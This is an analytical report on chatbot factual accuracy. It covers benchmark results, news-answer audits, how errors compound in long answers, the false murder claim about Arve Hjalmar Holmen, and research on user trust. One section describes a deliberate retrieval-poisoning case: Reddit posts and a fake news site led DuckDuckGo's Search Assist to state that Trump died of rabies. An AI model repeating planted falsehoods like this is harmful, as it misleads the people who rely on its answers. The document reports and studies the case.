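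### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which was then the right choice. One question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure for the share of policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, that the White House had begun or completed. The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from a different organisation.

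| Chatbot | Noticed the mistake | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. On the questions with a false premise, GPT-5 scored little better than the 16.7% expected from random guessing, and it accepted the premise 64% of the time. Claude often pointed out the mistake but then chose a wrong option anyway. That would be less harmful in a conversation, where the user would see the warning.

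The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the scores don't predict how often chatbots fail on ordinary slips. Some of the mistakes would also do little harm. A reader who learns that 53% of the policies are under way still has the main fact, even if the chatbot credits the wrong organisation.

Chatbots seem to do better when the false premise is already well known. In June 2026, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which several popular chatbots were asked, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" All of them rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. Across all the false stories tested, the chatbots gave correct rebuttals about three quarters of the time. Prominent propaganda soon attracts articles that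 correct it, which a search can find, but hardly anyone writes an article to correct one user's mix-up of two organisations.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows with its search results. At the request of The New York Times, which published the findings in April 2026, the startup Oumi tested them by running the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, as Google searches. The overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

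Oumi also checked whether the passages that Google linked to supported each sentence. It found that 37% of the correct overviews in October and 56% in February contained something that the passages did not fully support. The table combines the two measurements.

| Out of 100 overviews | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
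| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

Users therefore got more right answers in February, but fewer that they could fully check by following the links.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi calls such claims hallucinations and puts them at a third of all claims in the February overviews. But it checked only the answer to the question against a known truth, not the extra facts around it. It also had to assume that the model had seen only the linked passages, with their titles and URLs. If Google gave the model other text, some of these claims had a source that the links didn't show. The 56% is therefore a good measure of how hard the answers are to verify, but it doesn't reliably show how much the model invented.

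In two of the wrong answers, Google found the right page but misread it. For a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the website that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, yet the overview said there was no record of his induction. For another, it found the right tourism page but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. In a third wrong answer, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted one another.

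A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. SimpleQA does contain wrong answers, but they can't explain most of the errors. Wei and colleagues, who made SimpleQA, estimated that around 3% of it is faulty. Even if every faulty question had made a correct overview look wrong, about 6% of the February overviews would still have been wrong. Oumi adds that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original.

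The second objection is stronger. SimpleQA's developers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday searches are probably easier and produce fewer errors. The Decoder, like other outlets, multiplies the 9% by the number of Google searches to get millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions, which is very unlikely. But neither objection explains the decline in support, because Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

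Another weakness is that Oumi used models as graders. It checked their grading by hand, but describes a sample of only 25 overviews. The Decoder points out that the test does not show whether people would have found more correct information through ordinary search results. As a rough comparison with answering from memory, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of SimpleQA right without search in the test by Kalai and colleagues. The February overviews, which probably came from a smaller model, scored 20 points higher.

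### News answers judged by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. The study had 30 core questions about the news, according to Radiodays Europe.

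They judged whether each answer was accurate, gave proper sources, separated opinion from fact and provided enough context. A serious failure on any of these counted as a significant issue, and the EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Including smaller problems, 81% of answers had at least one problem, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

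Of the answers, 45% had a significant issue of some kind but only 20% had a major accuracy problem, so more than half of those with a significant issue had no major accuracy problem. This makes the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* misleading. The article gives the correct breakdown and reports that Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

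Several published examples concern who holds an office. ChatGPT referred to Pope Francis as alive months after his death, according to Page New Network's *AI Assistants Found to Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses* (2025). An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found the same kind of mistake. Tech.co's *Study* reports that ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. These examples don't show whether the old name came from the model's memory or from an old page the search found.

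The journalists in that first study found significant issues in 51% of answers. The drop to 45% in the second study is not a reliable measure of progress, because the first used only BBC staff and the second used journalists from many organisations. The EBU and BBC report that the assistants had improved, but warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

### Answers that change

A chatbot may be right on the day of a test and wrong the next day, because its search finds different pages or the model words its answer differently. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

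Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. More often, chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. They also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few for a general error rate, but most other tests use each question only once and would miss inconsistent answers.

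In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact put questions about false claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before it published its own articles on those claims, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. One question was whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies. The links it gave as evidence led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

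Corrections on the web helped. Every chatbot that had labelled a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real changed its answer after Full Fact published its article. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its answer then included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the developer API instead of the consumer apps, and two of its three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. OpenAI added that the testers had supplied links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. This matters because 32 of the 39 errors concerned pictures or videos, and a model without access to a picture has to guess from the text around it. Google said that its website debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. But Full Fact's corrections were online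 by then, so this retest doesn't show what users would have read while the claims were new. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate.

### How a joke became a search result

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search engine gave an answer stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The answer came from Search Assist, which DuckDuckGo describes as a feature that scans the web, writes a brief reply and links to one or two sources.

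The story seems to have started on r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* quotes one of the posts, which claimed that Trump had died on June 7 after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died, "aged 205". The post also claimed that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had promised that the bite would give Trump superpowers.

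A website called WKNA49 then carried the story as news. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes the article, which includes the same bite, advice from Kennedy and superpowers as the Reddit posts, so it very probably derives from them. It isn't clear who runs WKNA49. Tom's Guide calls it an official news channel, but other accounts of the case don't support that. Search Assist linked to the WKNA49 article and to an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

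The screenshot Futurism published shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which assumed he had died. Few accurate pages mention both Trump and rabies, so the fake article would have matched the search better than almost anything else. The model repeated its source accurately, and the ABC News link made the answer look better supported than it was. Someone who searched for news about Trump's health might never have seen the false claim.

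DuckDuckGo's model is unlikely to have learned the story in training, because the death had supposedly happened less than three weeks before the answer came to light, although AdNews writes that the model had "absorbed" the story. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, lists five models from other companies that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use, several of them small, but doesn't say which one wrote the answer. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company fixed the result and planned updates.

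When a chatbot searches the web, a single page can be enough to make it repeat a falsehood if nothing else matches the question, whereas planting a falsehood in a model's memory takes enough pages to influence its training. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots appeared to treat a false claim as more reliable when it was repeated often, and sometimes gave hoax sites the same weight as fact checks. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained live search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

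### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Test | Questions | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Difficult factual questions | 9% | Overviews with the wrong answer |
| Oumi, February 2026 | The same questions | 56% | Correct overviews with an unsupported claim |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day news, multiple choice | 4% to 31% | Wrong options chosen |
| Suzgun and colleagues | News questions with a false premise | 30% to 81% | Wrong options chosen |
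| EBU | General news questions | 45% | Answers with any significant issue |
| EBU | The same questions | 20% | Answers with a major accuracy problem |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims | 35% | Answers that repeated the claim |

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a minister took office on March 3, but links to a page that doesn't give the date. Suzgun and colleagues would count the answer as right, which would lower their error rate. Oumi would count it as correct but not fully supported, which would raise its rate of unsupported answers. An EBU journalist might record a significant sourcing issue, which would raise the EBU's rate of those issues.

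Even the figures for factual errors alone are hard to compare. The EBU's 20% comes from journalists judging everything in a full-length answer, while Oumi's 9% concerns one fact per overview. The EBU's answers were also more than six months older. SimpleQA's questions are harder than most searches, which pushes the error rate up, while BBC stories are easier to find than most local news, which pushes it down.

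Google's AI Overviews had a 15% error rate in October 2025, and so did GPT-5 in the Stanford audit. But the Google test used unusually hard questions, and the rate has since fallen to 9%. The Stanford audit was multiple-choice, and GPT-5's error rate would be higher without the options.

Apart from OpenAI's biographies, none of these tests deals only with people, and none sorts people by how well known they are. The Stanford audit suggests what such a test might find. Its retrieval failures were concentrated on local details and on names that few outlets mention, including incidents in villages. Search can tell a user who became finance minister last week because hundreds of pages report it, but a village councillor's birthplace may appear on only one page, which the search has to find.

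## What a fifteen percent error rate does to a whole answer

Google's AI Overviews answered 85% of short factual questions correctly in October 2025, and o1's hallucination rate on PersonQA was 16%. Each question in those tests asked for one fact, but a biography or an explanation makes many claims. The share of answers with at least one false claim can be far higher than the share of claims that are false, or no higher, depending on how the errors are spread across answers.

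### If errors are independent

Suppose each claim has a probability p of being false, and an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is then true with probability 1 − p. Two claims are both true with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n claims in an answer are true with probability (1 − p)^n. The rest of the time, the answer contains at least one false claim:

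answer error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.15 and an answer makes five claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.85^5, or 44%, so 56% of such answers contain at least one error.

| Claims in the answer | 15% of claims false | 5% of claims false | 1% of claims false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 96% | 64% | 18% |
| 35 | 99.7% | 83% | 30% |

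ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 had about 35 claims each. At that length, nearly every answer contains an error at a rate of either 5% or 15%, so the expected number of errors is more useful. This is the number of claims times the error rate (n × p), or about five false claims at 15% and two at 5%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to work out how many steps a model can complete before it has probably made a mistake. If p is the error rate, the chance of a flawless answer falls to one half after n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p) claims. This is 4.3 claims when 15% are false and 69 when 1% are. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length to 138 claims, so small improvements in an already accurate model make a big difference to long answers.

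Sinha and colleagues assume that a single mistake ruins the task. This is true of a long sum, where one wrong step makes the total wrong. But a politician's biography with three false claims out of 20 still contains 17 true ones. It may be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of the politician's career, though not for someone writing an obituary.

### If errors cluster

Suppose a model writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 150 of the 1,000 claims are false. If all the false claims are in 15 answers, the other 85 have no false claims. If they are spread as evenly as possible, every answer contains at least one. With a claim error rate of 15%, the share of answers containing an error can therefore be anywhere from 15% to 100%. The 80% in the table assumes that errors are independent.

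Errors cluster partly because models have learned much more about some subjects than others. In the earlier example, a model was wrong on 3% of its claims about famous people and 40% of its claims about obscure people, for an average of about 15%. Obscure people accounted for a third of the claims. If each answer has ten claims, and errors within each group are independent, 26% of the answers about famous people contain at least one error, compared with 99% of the answers about obscure people. Overall, 51% of answers contain at least one error.

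### Error rates in ordinary ChatGPT use

OpenAI published both rates for four models when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The prompts were typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and browsing was on. The chart also gives the number of correct claims per answer, which lets us work out the total number of claims. The last column applies the formula for independent errors.

| Model | False claims | Claims per answer | Answers with a major error | Answers with any error, if errors were independent |
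|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 4.8% | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 11.6% | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

The last column is slightly too high because it treats every answer as having the average length, but this explains little of the gap between the last two columns. A bigger reason is that OpenAI includes minor errors in the claim error rate but counts an answer as wrong only if it contains at least one major error. If errors were independent and between 14% and 23% of the false claims were major, the formula would reproduce the published figures.

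Clustering would also lower the answer error rate, and the chart doesn't show which explanation is right. But clustering alone probably doesn't explain gpt-5-thinking's result. If all its false claims were in 4.8% of its answers, those answers would have about seven false claims each, which is nearly every claim in an answer of average length.

About one in five answers from o3 and GPT-4o, the two models closest to a 15% claim error rate, contained a major error. The share with any error must have been at least as high, and could have been two thirds or more.

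Later models do better, but OpenAI's measurements are hard to compare over time. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that 93.9% of the model's ChatGPT answers had no errors when it could search, and 88.0% when it could not. It adds that the error rate for individual claims is far lower, because most answers contain many claims. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in five fields, including law, tax and current events.

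The card shows its overall figures only in charts. AIgazine, a news site, reports them as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. If these readings are right, the claim error rate for GPT-5 Thinking was about a quarter of the 4.5% in OpenAI's first card, while its answer error rate was higher than in that card. OpenAI had probably changed the method or the prompts. For example, a grader that splits each answer into more claims would lower the claim error rate without making any answer more accurate.

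If a model gets 0.8% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, about 15% of its 20-claim answers will contain at least one error. Someone who finds a mistake in one in seven long answers may therefore be using a model that gets more than 99% of its claims right.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports an answer error rate that counts answers with any factual error, so it can be compared more directly with the claim error rate, though only on deliberately difficult prompts. The two rates need not improve by the same proportion. If a model's claim error rate fell by 60%, from 15% to 6%, the error rate for answers with ten independent claims would fall by only 43%, from 80% to 46%.

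People's ratings of whole answers can miss errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, annotators rated each answer's overall accuracy and marked which of its sections contained errors. Most of the longer answers that received the highest accuracy rating had at least one section marked as containing an error.

### How an early error leads to later ones

A model writes each word as a continuation of the text so far, including its own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed that this could lead models to make false claims that they rejected when asked about them separately. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, one set each on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "yes" or "no" before giving their reasons.

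When asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. Once the answer began with "yes", it required a senator to support it, and a false example fit the text better than a retraction. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that Hale had attended Bowdoin. When checked separately like this, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

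Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the models could not answer in one step, so the high error rates (83% for GPT-4) do not describe ordinary use. Telling the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. But about 95% of the remaining wrong answers included such a claim.

Both models are long outdated. Sinha and colleagues tested newer ones on a task that required no outside knowledge. The prompt listed words and assigned each a number. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. To test whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, the researchers replaced the model's previous replies with ones in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They measured how often the model added correctly at turn 100.

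The models became less accurate as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models did better in long conversations, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier replies were correct. But they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest that this follows from next-word training, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

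Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they seem to have avoided the errors by working afresh at each turn rather than by correcting past mistakes. Deleting the earlier replies helped models that did not reason, while telling them to verify their answers helped only partly.

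It is unclear how far the result applies to a biography, which a model writes in one go. A reasoning model can check facts before it starts writing, but once the final text contains a false claim, the rest of the answer builds on it.

The closest evidence on factual answers comes from small open models with reasoning turned off. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used Claude with web search to label each claim in the models' answers as supported or unsupported. For Qwen3-8B, 23% of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was supported, and 65% when it was not. Some of this difference arises because the model has learned little about some topics and gets most claims about them wrong. Looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims reduces this effect, and the figures were then 29% and 50%.

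Chakrabarti also tried to prevent the second error after a first had occurred. Between an unsupported claim and the next claim, software used a larger model to adjust the next-word probabilities. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, depending on the model. The result suggests that the first error contributes to the second, although the larger model may also have supplied some knowledge.

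The paper's title refers to the finding that errors follow one another more strongly in larger models, as measured by the ratio of two error rates. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the 8-billion-parameter one, the chance of an error fell from 95% to 65% after another error, and from 74% to 23% after a supported claim. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but the ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.9 because the error rate after a supported claim fell faster.

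Dependence between neighbouring claims changes the answer error rate only modestly. If a model with a 15% claim error rate had the same ratio as Qwen3-8B, about 12% of claims after a true one would be false, and 33% of claims after a false one. Then 72% of ten-claim answers would contain an error, compared with 80% with independent errors. Differences between topics can have a larger effect, as in the example of famous and obscure people.

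Asking for important facts separately can limit errors that follow from earlier ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared requests for several facts in one answer with separate short questions about the same facts. Almost all the models were more accurate on the short questions. In the long answers, consecutive errors lowered accuracy on the next fact, and accuracy was also lower for facts requested later.

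### What one error implies about the rest

When a reader finds a false claim in an answer, how much they should distrust the other claims depends on how much the model's answers vary in quality.

Suppose the reader expects 15% of claims to be false but does not know the rate for this particular answer. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a standard way to describe such uncertainty. It works as if the reader had already seen a false claims and b true ones. The expected error rate is a ÷ (a + b), and finding a false claim adds one to a. The chance that the next claim is false then becomes:

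(a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1)

For Beta(15, 85), this is 16 ÷ 101, or 15.8%. For Beta(1.5, 8.5), it is 2.5 ÷ 11, or 22.7%. For Beta(0.15, 0.85), it is 1.15 ÷ 2, or 57.5%. All three start from an expected error rate of 15%.

| How much answers vary in accuracy | Next claim false, after one false claim | Next claim false, after one true claim | Answers with an error, out of those with ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
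| Not at all | 15% | 15% | 80% |
| Slightly: Beta(15, 85) | 15.8% | 14.9% | 79% |
| Moderately: Beta(1.5, 8.5) | 22.7% | 13.6% | 68% |
| Greatly: Beta(0.15, 0.85) | 57.5% | 7.5% | 37% |
| Every answer is all true or all false | 100% | 0% | 15% |

With Beta(15, 85), the reader is confident that nearly every answer has an error rate close to 15%, so finding one false claim hardly changes their estimate of that answer's error rate. With Beta(0.15, 0.85), the reader thinks most answers are almost entirely true and a few are almost entirely false, so a false claim suggests that the answer is one of those few.

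The last column also shows this difference. As errors cluster more, fewer answers contain any, and readers should take the first error they find more seriously.

Someone who asks only about celebrities may reasonably expect similar accuracy each time, but someone who asks about all sorts of people should expect it to vary a lot. The results for Qwen3-8B are closest to the fourth row, since an error was 42 percentage points more likely after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, compared with 50 points in that row. But Qwen3-8B had a much higher error rate overall, and neighbouring claims are more closely linked than claims from different parts of an answer.

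The calculation also assumes that the claim the reader checked is typical of the others, which it may not be. If the reader picked the most doubtful claim in the answer, finding it false is weaker evidence against the rest. The kind of error matters too. A birth year that is off by one may come from a single misprint in the training text. If the answer gives the wrong profession, the model may have mixed up two people with the same name, and everything it wrote about the person's career is suspect.

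### Marked uncertainty

A model can make its errors less of a problem by marking the claims it is unsure of. The number of errors stays the same, but the reader has a much better idea of where they are. Suppose that 15 of 100 claims are false, and the model flags 20 claims as uncertain, ten of which are false. The other 80 claims then contain five errors, an error rate of 6.25%, compared with 50% among the flagged claims.

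The flags help only because the flagged claims are more likely to be false than the others. If the model had flagged 20 claims at random, about three of them would have been false, and the error rate among the other 80 would still have been about 15%. A general warning that the answer may contain mistakes also doesn't show which claims are more likely to be false.

Flagging more claims usually catches more errors but gives the reader more to check. If the model flagged 60 of 100 claims and caught 14 of the 15 errors, only one of the remaining 40 claims would be false, but the reader would have to check or do without the 60 flagged ones.

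Real models do not yet reliably mark their errors. In the SimpleQA figures from Kalai and colleagues, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

Errors that follow from earlier ones may be especially hard to flag. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, a sign of doubt that is high when several samples from a model differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, it was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in the series. Nearly four fifths of the unsupported claims in this comparison came after the first, so a system that relied on semantic entropy would tend to miss errors in the larger group.

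### When to check a claim

Checking every claim takes time, and for many claims it isn't worth it. If an error would cause a loss L, and checking costs c, a reader should check a claim when:

p × L > c

With p = 0.15, checking is worthwhile when the loss from an error would be more than about 6.7 times the effort of checking. A date that takes two minutes to look up is worth checking if the results of using a wrong one would take more than about 13 minutes to fix. The table applies the rule to other claims that take two minutes to check.

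| Claim | Chance that it is false | Check it if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim, with nothing else to go on | 15% | 13 minutes |
| A claim the model flagged | 50% | 4 minutes |
| A claim it did not flag | 6.25% | 32 minutes |
| The next claim after one error, where answers vary greatly | 57.5% | 3.5 minutes |
| A claim by a model with a 1% error rate | 1% | 200 minutes |

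The rule assumes that a check always finds any error and prevents the whole loss. If a check finds only four errors in five, the expected saving falls to 0.15 × 0.8 × L, and fewer claims are worth checking. But one good source may settle several claims at once, which reduces the effort of checking each one. A reader who opens a politician's official biography to confirm a birth date can confirm the offices and election years on the same page.

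Even a very low error rate justifies a check when an error could do serious harm. A wrong drug dose could injure a patient, and looking up the correct one takes a few minutes. In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI similarly tells users to double-check the model's answers for anything critical.

### The false murder conviction of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Claim error rates weight every claim equally, although L can differ enormously between claims. An answer may therefore get its main point wrong and still score almost the same. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal answers with versions in which the key information was wrong. FActScore, the share of supported claims, was only about 5–7% lower for the altered answers.

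An answer about a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, shows how much harm a few false claims can do. When Holmen asked ChatGPT for information about himself, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the answer also correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town.

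noyb, a data protection group, filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had violated Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. It also argued that OpenAI could not avoid this duty by warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

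An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. A claim error rate counts a wrong date of birth the same as a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, though the first may be only a nuisance and the second could lose someone a job or put them in danger. In noyb's view both errors broke the accuracy rule, but a reader deciding what to check should treat them very differently.

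The correct details could also give false reassurance. Someone who knew Holmen slightly might have recognised the home town and the children. Under Beta(0.15, 0.85), three true claims lower the expected error rate for the next one from 15% to under 4%. But that calculation treats all claims alike, and a correct home town is very weak evidence for a criminal conviction. The reader would need to check the accusation itself, such as in court records or news reports.

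The false claims, by contrast, did depend on one another. Without the murder conviction there would have been no prison sentence, so the whole story may have followed from one early error. No one outside OpenAI can easily test this. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*, it is unclear how ChatGPT produced the answer.

OpenAI said the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb confirmed that ChatGPT now searches the web when asked who a person is and that it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but warned that the model might still store the false information.

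## How people's trust responds to errors

Errors reduce people's trust only if people notice them. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could tell at once that ChatGPT's story about a murder conviction was false, but a stranger reading the same answer could not. If a model gets 15 of 100 claims wrong and a reader recognises three of those errors, the reader has seen an error rate of 3%.

When people in experiments learn which answers were wrong, their trust falls, and some of the loss spreads to other topics. Without that information, people have great difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

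### Forecasts that miss

The best-known evidence on how people respond to errors they notice comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which is older than chatbots. Its five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, compared a statistical model with a human forecaster. In the first study, participants estimated how past applicants to an MBA course had ranked among their classmates. One group saw the model's estimates for 15 applicants along with the true results, another saw how accurate their own estimates were, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

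The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that tested this, even people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares the control group with the groups that saw only one forecaster's results. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers.

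| Study | Participants | Human forecaster | Model, results not seen | Model, results seen | Human, results not seen | Human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | The participant | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 3a | 410 | The participant | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b | 1,036 | The participant | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 354 | Someone else | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

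Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes. Their confidence ratings support this less clearly when the human is someone other than the participant. In Study 4, seeing the results lowered confidence in the model by 0.44 points and in the other person by 0.32, so people may just be more forgiving of their own mistakes. But the same participants still became less likely to bet on the model after seeing its results, and seeing the other person's results did not make them significantly less likely to bet on that person.

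These participants were reacting to forecasts that nearly always missed by some amount, not to occasional errors. In the MBA task, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average. Participants also learned the true result every time, which chatbot users rarely do. According to the follow-up paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Chatbot users can modify any answer, so they may be slower to give up on a chatbot.

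### Confident errors and slow recovery

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game that is closer to question answering. Each participant saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a confidence percentage. For each one, they decided whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. The researchers collected about 18,000 decisions from roughly 300 participants.

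For the control group, the system was wrong about 30% of the time, usually with low confidence. These participants learned to use the confidence percentages. They bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly. A second group saw the same kind of answers, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence of 70% to 100%. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% correctly.

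The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. The earnings in the table start at answer 19, after the confident errors.

| Confident errors | Share of the 60 answers | Average bet, to answer 40 | Average bet, after answer 40 | Judged correctly, to answer 40 | Judged correctly, after answer 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | $1.88 |
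| 3 | 5% | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 11.7% | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 15% | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | $1.18 |

One confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three did. After five, the late bets were 22% lower than in the control group, even though the system had behaved normally for at least 25 answers. More errors did not lower the bets further. Participants with nine confident errors still bet 5.8 cents near the end, so they had lost some trust but far from all. They had more trouble judging which answers to believe and earned 43% less than the control group.

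The system got roughly 40% of its 60 answers wrong. The nine confident errors made up 15% of the answers, and about 30% of the other 51 answers were also wrong. The nine confident errors came in a row, which a user would notice more easily than nine errors scattered over several weeks. Bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. Someone who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that, so a low bet may mean that the person no longer knew how to read the confidence percentages.

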